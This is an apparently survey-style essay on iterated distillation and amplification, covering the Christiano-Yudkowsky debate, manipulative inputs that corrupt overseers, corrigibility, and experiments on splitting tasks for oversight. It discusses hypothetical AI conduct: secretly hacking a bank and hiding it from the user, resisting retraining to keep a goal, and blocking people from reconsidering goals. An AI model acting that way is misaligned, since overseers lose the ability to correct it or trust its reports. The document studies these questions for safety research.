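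One commenter thought copying was the wrong aim. People are good at unfamiliar problems and at setting direction, while AI systems are fast and have more knowledge, so a model trained to resemble its user loses some of what it could add. The amplifier frame involves this loss in exchange for predictability. IDA needs resemblance only where H's judgement enters the loop, in choosing what to ask and how to interpret the answers. The distilled model can reach those answers in its own way.

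## The case against: aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

The inductive argument assumes that a team is aligned if all its members are, whether H does the work herself or a proxy stands in for her. Yudkowsky disputed this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He thought the difficulties he raised together meant that the method could produce a powerful aligned AI only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them. He thought that other approaches to alignment would run into most of them too, and that researchers had barely begun to work on them directly.

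### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks only English and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argued that since the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the system he is part of. Yudkowsky argues instead that the whole room may understand Chinese although the man does not, and that in that case the man has no influence over what the room says. For example, the man's taste in food would not affect what the room orders for dinner.

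Yudkowsky's argument against amplification has the same structure:

1. A person's good intentions can guide only what she understands.
2. A large team can work out things that none of its members understands.
3. The members' good intentions therefore do not guide those things.
4. So a team of aligned members need not be aligned, unless some further assumption makes it so.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large team would look like before distillation compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass questions to each other by phone number, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Letting the members break the rules at their discretion would not help, because they could not tell when to do so. For example, a copy of the transport planner asked to estimate how long a bus lasts could refuse to answer, but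 she cannot know whether her estimate will be used in a transit plan or a scheme to bankrupt the bus company.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is automatically aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search or select for some result. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. One commenter called this self-delusion, since even ordinary employees pursue their own interests at their employer's expense. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and did not claim to have done so. He added that human employees have an evolutionary history of self-interest.

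He also gave examples of how a well-meaning group could go wrong. In *Universality and security amplification*, he describes ideas that spread through a group because they are good at spreading, and which might come to work as harmful plans of their own. A more mundane danger is the way someone splits a question. Suppose H wants to know what to do for a user and asks two subquestions: "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best by those values?" The answer to the first is only an estimate, but the second treats it as exact. If the estimate is that a city wants short journeys, the best plan by that standard may include stopping the council from reconsidering that goal.

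In his exchange with Dai about this example, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do *given that* the estimate is a best guess about the user's values. The answer can then include checking with the user. Even a request about making toast should be for the fastest way to make it corrigibly, or for the drawbacks of each method along with its speed.

H therefore has to know which kinds of question introduce harmful optimisation, and Christiano concedes that being sensible is not enough. He expects this to go well mainly because he expects theoretical progress on what causes incorrigible behaviour. He and Yudkowsky both accept that a team of aligned members is not automatically aligned. Yudkowsky asked for a narrower assumption that does hold, and Christiano proposes that nobody has introduced harmful optimisation. Without a definition of harmful optimisation, though, nobody can check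 whether a proposed way of splitting questions introduces it.

### How exact a copy has to be

Imitation was the part of the proposal that most interested Yudkowsky. He thought an exact copy of a good person would escape a problem he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Rewarding the AI for solved cubes therefore doesn't ensure that its programs do nothing else.

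His argument that imitation cannot solve this problem in practice runs as follows:

1. An exact copy of a person has only the properties that the person has, so it contains no hidden extras.
2. An inexact copy may contain them. If the standard is that nobody can tell the copy from the original, it may have any harmful property that people cannot detect.
3. Exact imitation of a person takes more ability than outperforming her.
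4. Anyone able to make the copy therefore already has a superhuman system, and has to trust it to do the copying faithfully.

Yudkowsky supports the third step by pointing out that imitating the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pen and paper. Yudkowsky allows that some inexact copies would be safe. He would trust a copy not to hide phone signals in its programs if developers somehow knew that it behaved exactly like Christiano except for being five IQ points less intelligent.

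Christiano once suggested training perhaps a million predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest. When they disagreed, the system would ask a real person and drop the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky estimated how much human work this would take for a team that exchanges a quadrillion messages, where corrupting any of a billion of them would be enough for an attack. A dishonest predictor would need to shift only about a millionth of its probability onto false messages. A million checks would then change the odds between it and an honest predictor by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million checks, which he doubled to allow for predictors that got lucky. Each check uses a day of someone's work, so 14 million would take about 56,000 working years.

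Christiano thought clever mathematics could probably reduce this to a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, and he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

Christiano mainly replied that he does not rely on exact imitation, which he also considers implausible. He hopes to catch hidden harmful behavior in two other ways. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer judges a weaker agent and has some access to the agent's internal reasoning, for instance because the agent shares weights with a model trained to explain it. The other is to search for situations in which the agent would behave very badly, or for proof that none exist. With both methods in place, a copy could make many mistakes without any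 of them serving a harmful goal. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either method was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

This reply answers the demand for exactness, but it makes the proposal depend more heavily on amplification. Informed oversight needs an overseer smarter than the agent, and in this proposal the overseer is the team. If the Chinese room argument is right about the team, the proposal has no trustworthy overseer. Experiments on training can show how often models acquire unwanted goals, but they do not settle whether a team can detect those goals in a system much more capable than any of its members.

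### People who work for a day

A team might also be too weak. Yudkowsky assumed that each member works for at most a day, because Christiano's training method needs many examples and could not collect enough if each one took a month. His argument was roughly this:

1. Some problems require concepts that nobody can learn in a day and that no everyday comparison conveys.
2. No member of the team ever holds such a concept.
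3. The team can still solve the problem if its members follow rules that together run a more intelligent program.
4. In that case the program does the thinking, and its aims need not be theirs.

The first three steps amount to the claim that the team needs help from something its members do not understand, and the last returns to the Chinese room. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks. Inventing it requires a real grasp of calculus, but the members start the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He did not see how any number of them could invent the technique except by operating a machine they did not understand. He also doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. But he thought a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things.

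The team could gain ability without understanding by searching through huge numbers of possible answers for those its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search of this kind to find answers that manipulate the members. Christiano agreed that this would put the project back where it started.

He thought that with moderate training people could learn to split up even the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, and that experiments should settle the disagreement. In the comments he predicted good demonstrations within one or two years. When someone asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said that they had not, and that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. He suggested checking again after another year and counting a lack of improvement as further evidence.

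Much may depend on how long each person works. One commenter was willing to believe that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match a single scientist working for a year. Each might spend a day or two learning what her predecessors had found and the rest of the week adding to it. The same commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, unless they acted as "human transistors". Another participant feared that on creative problems, catching up might take the whole week, leaving no time for new work. By these estimates, the fifteen-minute sessions often used to illustrate IDA are too short.

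The best answer in that discussion was to split up the knowledge as well as the work. One person could understand claim A and another claim B, while a third reasoned about "the theory that satisfies both" and questioned them both. Flashes of insight are harder to divide, but the team could generate many random proposals and check them all, as long as it had a check that bad proposals could not pass.

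### What the overseer gets to see

Some inputs may turn a well-meaning person against the project. Christiano calls a series of messages that does this an attack, and his examples include a clever argument for sabotaging the team. Reliability amplification does not protect against such an attack, because all the copies that vote have read the same argument.

Security amplification, which limits what each copy sees, is meant to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. *Universality and security amplification* explains the reasoning using a measure of question complexity. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and *k*⁰ the complexity of the basic questions that people cannot split. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the group can split every dangerous question until all the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Repeatedly building groups out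 of such groups should keep raising the complexity of the simplest attack until no attacker could find one.

Christiano measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to come up when he invents questions at random without trying to do harm. If *μ*(Q) is the probability of question Q, then

*k*(Q) = −log *μ*(Q)

Half the time, he imagines taking a random question and then picking a random subquestion from the process of answering it. A subquestion such as "When did this happen?" can come from many different parent questions. One might ask whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, and another whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each parent question produces *N* subquestions, the probability of the subquestion Q′ is more than the combined probability of all its possible parents divided by 2*N*:

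*μ*(Q′) > Σ *μ*(Q*ᵢ*) / 2*N*

Q′ is therefore simpler than any parent that accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of that combined probability. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

Christiano also considered how to test whether the basic questions are safe. Someone who writes one question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search would, so a year of work by those ten people might be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions. He felt fairly safe about a set of 10⁸ possible questions and quite unsafe about 10³⁰.

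William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, worked out what these limits would mean for an overseer. He distinguishes two arrangements:

- High-bandwidth oversight: H has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much of the material as she can in that time.
- Low-bandwidth oversight: H sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. She can pass the rest of the material on to other copies without looking at it.

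Sets of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple greyscale image. A designer could in principle record H's response to every possible input and replace her with the resulting table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

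Saunders believed that Christiano intended the low-bandwidth version, and warned against mixing the two versions when judging the proposal. A person who reads a whole problem and asks sensible assistants for help seems likely to cope with many tasks, but Christiano's confidence was in the version where she never reads the whole problem. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after making this distinction. He thought high-bandwidth oversight might still be useful for limited tasks over a limited time, while researchers looked for something safer. His post won $2,000 in Christiano's competition for criticisms.

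### Dai's dilemma

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that neither arrangement will teach an AI to be corrigible. Dai first considers a fluent translator, who cannot write down everything she knows because much of her skill works only when she reads a complete sentence. If each copy of her sees only one or two words, the copies lose that skill.

Dai thinks the same is true of being helpful. When he tries to act corrigibly, he builds a picture of the person he is helping and uses it to work out what they mean. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the person's values and, above all, keeps them in control. He can't explain most of this process. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss that they were ambiguous. If she sees the whole request and its context, she can use her full judgement, but this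 also exposes her to manipulative material. A corrupted copy could then pass the attack on to others.

Suppose a contractor sends the transport planner a long, flattering proposal for a tram line. If she reads it all, it may persuade her. A copy who sees only the claim that maintenance will cost 20% less than the national average can check the figure, but will not notice that a definition thirty pages earlier excludes the cost of replacing the track. No copy has read enough to suspect that the proposal is meant to mislead.

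Under Christiano's formula, a subquestion counts as simpler only if the person answering it cannot easily guess the question it came from. But she would often need that larger question to notice that something was wrong. Saunders similarly argued, in discussing Eric Langlois's objection that hidden instructions could take over the whole system, that showing each copy less may protect the copy but make it harder for the system to detect the instructions.

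Christiano accepted that splitting tasks into small pieces would lose some abilities, but proposed doing it anyway. The pieces would go to what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to perhaps the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, a team of such overseers might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He hoped the team could still learn to use dictionaries, human experts and other outside sources well. Dai replied that consulting outside experts raises the same dilemma. An AI that asks them large questions may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted answers, while one that asks only small questions will not learn enough.

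The two also meant different things by corrigibility. Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, without realising that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack *because* it knew the user would correct it. He thought deliberate avoidance of correction would be easier to rule out than every possible misunderstanding, because the AI has to take active steps to do it.

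Dai then added a note at the top of his post saying that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. He pointed out that some of the help in Christiano's published description seems to require understanding people almost as well as another person would. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to his public writing and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his plan at the time. The narrower definition makes corrigibility easier to preserve, but an AI that is corrigible only in that sense could still misunderstand its user in dangerous ways. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a November 2025 post, still links to Dai's argument.

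Dai also asked why the system would need a person who could not use her intuition, when researchers could write an algorithm instead. Christiano replied that a person's responses to short inputs are still richer than anything researchers could write by hand, and that IDA could make a hopelessly slow algorithm practical. He thought that if amplification worked well, it was about equally likely to rest on a small set of reasoning steps that researchers understood or on a messier set learned from people.

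Christiano had listed this kind of difficulty in *Prize for probable problems* among the obstacles that might defeat the whole approach. Some important parts of thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. Dai's argument makes it plausible that being helpful is one of these parts.

### Whether a trained disposition would last

All these arguments concern how the team is put together. Another objection, the problem of reflective stability, would apply even if every round produced a corrigible model. A mind that makes deep discoveries revises the concepts and methods it thinks with as well as its factual beliefs, and its goals influence those revisions. A property will survive many such changes only if something in the mind keeps restoring it. Training can make a model defer to its principal today without giving it any reason to keep deferring.

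An AI might learn to leave "the people in charge" in control, but after years of research have a very different idea of what a person is, or of what being in charge means. It could then still follow its rule while doing something its makers would never have accepted. IDA offers some protection, because in each round a new overseer trains a new model and can correct such changes. But that overseer is made up of copies of the previous model, whose concepts may already have shifted, and H may see too little of the whole system to notice the shift.

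Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a more direct threat to stability. An AI that has only partly learned its intended goal will often have a reason to resist further training, since it can usually achieve its present goal better by keeping it. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and looks for ways to construct such goals. An AI with such a goal would not resist correction, but its developers would still have to notice that it needed correcting.

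*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims a formal guarantee for an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and completing its task. The guarantee covers a simple game about switching off an AI and extends to agents that create copies of themselves over many steps. This is relevant to IDA, which also depends on a property passing from one system to the next. But the extended guarantee assumes that the agent has learned each objective to within a small error. According to the objection from reflective stability, the written objectives may stop driving the system, and a proof that starts from those objectives cannot rule this out.

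A commenter under Yudkowsky's post rejects the pessimists' comparison with human evolution. No one was trying to keep people's aims fixed on reproduction as humans evolved, whereas AI developers can test a system in unusual situations, inspect its reasoning, and use an overseer nearly as intelligent as the system in training. The commenter therefore argues that producing a corrigible AI would be more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about one precise goal. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that training cannot produce corrigibility. It is a weaker answer to the question of whether corrigibility would last, because an AI, unlike a docile animal, might spend years rethinking what it should be docile towards.

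People may not need corrigibility to last forever. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His plan for AI safety is to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough for people to use their labour. If developers used each system for limited work and replaced it before its concepts had changed much, its corrigibility would have to last only until then. But developers would need a way to tell how fast the concepts were changing, and deep research is the work most likely to change them.

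## Whether hard tasks can be split into parts people can do

IDA improves a model only if a person working with several copies of it does better than one copy would alone. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption of their method. It has to hold in every round, and the task has to be split until each part is small enough for one person to do in a short session. Factored cognition means solving a hard task this way, with each participant seeing only a small part of it.

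Splitting a task might let a system answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, and it might let a person notice when a stronger system's answer is wrong. IDA needs both the gain in ability and the gain in oversight, because the team has to outperform the current model and also give the next one a training signal that the person can endorse. Most of the recent successful experiments show a gain in ability without showing a gain in oversight.

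### Five tasks with a known way to split them

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of H. They assumed that good ways to split the tasks existed and tested whether a model could learn from them.

One of the five tasks starts with a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. A question gives an item, *x*, and asks where it will be after *k* shuffles, for *k* up to 63. If *σ*(*x*) is where the item goes in one shuffle, the program splits the question using two rules:

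*σ*²ᵏ(*x*) = *σ*ᵏ(*σ*ᵏ(*x*))

*σ*²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *σ*(*σ*ᵏ(*σ*ᵏ(*x*)))

To find where an item will be after 63 shuffles, the program uses the current model to predict its position after 31, uses it again to predict where an item starting from there will be after another 31, and looks up the final shuffle. Splitting the problem until only single shuffles remained would take 63 look-ups. But once the model can handle 31 shuffles, the program can produce a training example for 63 with two model predictions and one look-up.

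| Task | How the program splits a question | Times training consulted the program |
|---|---|---|
| Where an item ends up after many shuffles | Halves the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| The value of a variable defined by earlier variables | Asks for the two variables in its definition, then looks up the result | 6,000 |
| The label shared by a group of connected points | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks for that point's label | 20,000 |
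| The shortest distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first point on the path and the distance from there, then adds one | 24,000 |
| The sum of a function over every pattern matching, say, 0\*\*1\*\* | Fills the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and adds the two results | 10,000 |

To find the first point on a shortest path, the program gets one suggestion from the model and a second either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It then keeps the one that the model estimates is closer to the destination. The program has no method of its own for finding the point, so this split only improves on the model's guess, but repeating it over many rounds was enough to teach the model the task.

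Training began with small versions of each task, which grew larger whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. The models learned all five tasks and were at most modestly slower than models trained on correct answers. Each extra layer of splitting reduced accuracy slightly, because the team needed several right answers from the model to produce one right answer, but the drop stayed small enough for training to continue.

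The conditions were unusually favourable. The program never chose a bad split, and it always received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, whereas a person makes both kinds of mistake. Christiano and colleagues add that the experiments do not show whether a model could learn the messy splits that real tasks need. The results are good evidence that the loop can be stable when someone already knows how to split the task.

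### People who see only one piece

Ought, a research organisation, used human participants to test whether people can split tasks. In 2018 it was building two web applications for these tests (Ought, 2018). Mosaic had participants divide questions into a tree of subquestions, much as HCH does. Relay imposed no such structure, so that researchers could see what strategies people came up with. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, lists a Relay Programming experiment with puzzles like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs.

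The main drawback of a relay is that every newcomer has to learn what the others have found. In another relay experiment inspired by factored cognition, each participant had ten minutes. Some later participants used their turns to tidy the notes and write out clear next steps, and some problems seemed too large for anyone to make progress on in ten minutes.

Defenders of factored cognition argue that someone thinking alone for a hundred years also solves one subproblem at a time, choosing each based on the last. If they are right, a relay differs from one long effort mainly in how much carries over between sessions, and better notes might remove much of that difference. They also doubt that a small experiment could refute the idea. One of them never expected a handful of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional techniques such as reusing stored results or automating some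 of the splitting. He thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would support a safety case, even though failure would not show that factored cognition cannot work.

In its best-documented experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. When participants judged a claim with no argument beneath it, they did no better than chance. With one or two layers of argument, their combined judgements separated true claims from false ones better than chance across a range of settings. Participants could sometimes identify a false claim because one step in its defence looked wrong.

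This experiment tested oversight, and the results were modestly encouraging, though Ought acknowledged methodological limitations. The researchers had built the arguments themselves, so participants did not have to work out how to split anything. The method is also sensitive to ordinary mistakes. If an argument has seven steps and participants wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a sound argument is accepted only 48% of the time. Requiring two rejections before dismissing an argument would mean accepting more sound arguments, but also accepting a false claim whose defence contains a single bad step.

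Owain Evans, who announced the results on the forum LessWrong, said the aim was to learn how viable IDA, debate and related methods are. The experiments involved no machine learning. In the only comment under the announcement, a reader asks what happened to this work and what that implies for alignment methods based on factored cognition.

In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied recursive summarisation with human feedback to books. The method summarises the parts of a text and then summarises those summaries, until one summary covers the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as an early success in applying these ideas to a realistic task. Books suit the method because they are already divided into chapters and most plots can be condensed without losing their outline. A detective novel would be a harder test,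 because a detail in the second chapter may matter only to someone who knows the ending, and whoever summarises that chapter has no reason to keep it.

All these experiments predate the current generation of language models. Later researchers mostly gave the splitting to the models themselves.

### What organisations suggest about HCH

Without a demonstration on real tasks, Christiano and colleagues based their case partly on organisations, which often greatly outperform individuals despite their internal rivalries.

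The alignment researcher John Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He thinks that people in organisations are bad at splitting problems, and that a major obstacle is assigning credit, that is, working out which part of a joint effort made it succeed or fail. If the transport planner's cost comparison turned out to be wrong, the fault could be in any of a hundred answers or in how somebody divided the question.

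Wei Dai, a sceptic about HCH, replied that a large part of the problem in real organisations must come from people trying to claim credit. Economists explain inefficiency in firms and markets by assuming that the participants have different interests, and most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. HCH consists of copies of one person, who share her aims, and in theory it has unlimited free labour. Dai asked why those two advantages would not be enough.

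Wentworth answered that start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly seemed to want the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. He also expected copies in HCH to play down evidence against their own answers, because people do this by reflex even when they gain nothing from it. Claims with hidden weaknesses would then be more likely to be passed up the tree.

Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house $1 for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the negotiating, even though they had already trusted each other to be honest. The price helped each of them see how much their plans would burden the others, which they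 had found hard to work out.

The example shows that people with shared aims still need a way to pass on information. It applies only partly to IDA, where every subquestion takes about the same short session and the copies have no plans of their own to trade. But even with a shared aim, a copy answering a subquestion does not know how much the rest of the task depends on its answer, and the person who receives that answer does not know how far to trust it.

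One reply was that HCH could devote 90% or even 99% of its effort to such problems, by having copies check other copies and design better procedures. No human organisation could devote that much. Wentworth thought that designing the procedures would be about as hard as the alignment problem. He accepted that copying people might change a great deal, but called HCH a terrible way to organise the copies.

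Neither side had measured this. Wentworth's point about start-ups is a reason to expect teams to be inefficient, but IDA can tolerate a lot of inefficiency, since the team only has to do slightly better than one copy working alone. His point about hidden weaknesses is more serious because it concerns whether the team's final answers are true, not only whether the team is efficient.

### Language models that call themselves

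Language models have made it much easier to test whether splitting tasks raises ability. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that puts a long prompt into a programming environment instead of feeding it directly to the model. At first the model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and a short opening passage. It then writes code that reads parts of the text, calls a language model on as many pieces as it needs, and stores the answers. At a recursion depth of 1, these calls go to an ordinary language model. At greater depths, each called model can use its own environment to split its piece further.

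The most demanding test, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 questions, each of which requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the text directly. It scored 43.9 with the programming environment but no calls to another model, 58.0 with calls at depth 1, and 76.0 with calls at depth 3. The calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, so GPT-5 had found parts that a weaker system could do. But more than half of the total gain came from handling the text with code, without any delegation.

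Greater recursion depth did not help every model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the experiments with two other models and added a second level of recursion. The table gives scores from both papers. OOLONG is a simpler test that requires labelling nearly every entry in a text and combining the labels.

| Test and model | Model alone | No further calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
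|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 (Wang) | 0.0 | – | 42.1 | 33.7 | – |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 (Wang) | 86.6 | – | 60.0 | 55.0 | – |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline at greater depths to programming errors. The model often wrote faulty code, and when each call could write its own code, the errors spread to the calls below.

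Wang's experiment had only one run of 20 questions per condition and used shorter texts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. DeepSeek's improvement from 0 to 42.1 also looks larger than it was. Wang found that the model had worked out answers on its own but written long explanations where the test required a fixed format. Kimi K2 could already handle the texts, and splitting them made its results worse.

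One of DeepSeek's mistakes shows what can go wrong when a model gets a question without its context. The task was to find some "special magic numbers" hidden in a long document. At depth 2, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which were unrelated to the document. Physicists call these magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. On this kind of task, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds by itself and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

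A further experiment tests separately whether a model can do the parts of a problem and whether it can find them. LongCoT-mini contains long reasoning problems made of interdependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems without splitting them, 50.6% when it could split them, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to do so. Splitting without hints raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints, the mathematics score was 32.0%. The model could evidently do more of the mathematical parts than it had identified without hints. In IDA, H identifies the parts, so this result suggests that she could contribute a lot if she knows how to split the problem.

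*Recursive Language Models* also reports two attempts to train models to work this way. In one, a small model learned from 1,000 successful runs by a much larger model and improved by a median of 28% across four unrelated tests. In the other, a small model was trained to find items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, with rewards from an automatic check, and then handled texts of a million tokens. Neither is IDA's loop, because the first copies a stronger system that already exists and the second relies on a score that a program can compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models could improve by learning from their own recursive runs, which would be closer to distillation.

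*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement that resembles weak HCH. The model opens a separate context for each subproblem, reads only that context while it works, and returns only the answer. This keeps every call short, but the model can't see information elsewhere in the problem that might help it solve the subproblem.

These results show that some tasks that defeat a capable model can be split into parts that a weaker model can do, and that the capable model sometimes finds the split without help. But every score comes from comparing answers with an answer key, whereas H has to decide whether an answer is right without knowing it in advance. Zhang and colleagues say that methods for putting guardrails on such systems are highly underexplored.

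### Splitting as help for an overseer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that splitting a task is useful for oversight only if each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole. Some parts of an important question will still call for judgement. For example, deciding whether a new AI agent is secretly working against its developers might involve judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about that agent. Experts may disagree about this, and if they misjudge it, every conclusion that cites the experiment is in doubt. Existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct judgement on each part. The paper leaves open how far alignment research can be split into parts that are easier to judge correctly.

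In two experiments from 2026, language models and people worked together on tasks that had been split into parts. In the first, Xu and colleagues used 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The model split each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, then answered each subtask and reported its confidence. People recruited online answered the subtasks on which it was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the answers into a final one.

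Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that needed a web search, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It did not change on three tests of detecting deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are based on very few questions. The science test had only about 15, so a change in five or six answers would account for the whole fall.

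For the long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so the 25-point gain mostly reflects what GPT-5-mini could do once it had divided the question. The gain provides almost no evidence on whether people can do the parts of a hard task.

The failure on deception is more informative. GPT-5-mini was given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something while giving gardening advice. It produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the people who answered them had no chance to notice. Dai had predicted this kind of loss, arguing that someone who sees only fragments will miss the purpose of the whole. Here a poor split caused the loss, and a better one might have prevented it. But an overseer who does not yet know that she is looking for deception would have no reason to ask for one.

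Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in the second experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had Google's Gemini state the overall goal first and explain how each subtask related to it. When Gemini was confident about a subtask, it filled in an answer that the human rater could edit. The rater did the remaining subtasks, and Gemini then either split the unresolved ones further or proposed a final answer for the rater to review. The 3,957 tasks were typical of AI oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans or dishonest answers. The study had 416 raters, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human verdict.

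Raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% unassisted to 64.5% when they worked through subtasks. The improvement came entirely from questions that Gemini, working alone, had answered correctly. On the questions Gemini had answered wrongly, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, it fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

This is the wrong kind of improvement for training, because the overseer became worse at catching the model's mistakes and she is the only protection against rewarding them. Her greater accuracy when the model is already right adds little to the training signal. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that splitting the tasks had helped.

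Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between groups do not establish that the subtasks caused the change. They also tested a rather weak form of human participation. On one set of questions about culture, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reading answers already filled in. In IDA, the person chooses the subquestions herself, which may keep her thinking about the problem. But she too has to combine a model's answers, and in later rounds those answers will usually be good, so she may get used to accepting them.

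Other results are more favourable. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. That is closer to IDA's design, in which H collects answers to small factual questions before reaching her own conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2023 that splitting questions made a model's stated reasoning more faithful to how it had reached its answer. Sandoval and Rushing (2025) argue in *Factor(t,u)* that factored cognition strengthens the monitoring of an AI its operators do not trust.

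Researchers have tested debate, the method most closely related to IDA, in a form that fits the problem better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge rewards a stronger model more accurately after hearing a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. As its title indicates, the paper finds that debate helps. It also cites an earlier study of four oversight games, including a version of the party game Mafia. Debate did best among the methods tested in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

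Some tasks may not split. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise instead. Each expert sees the whole question and rules out answers within her own field. A heart specialist might not know what is wrong with a patient but could rule out heart disease. Ruling out answers gives a weaker training signal than identifying the correct one, and the method works only when the possible answers divide neatly between fields, but nobody has to understand a fragment of the task out of context.

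### What result would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need tasks too large for one session, with answers known only to the researchers. It could use the security review. The researchers could build a large network, plant a route of attack that runs through several machines, and have a strong model write reviews, some of which miss that route. People who know much less about security than the model would then judge the reviews.

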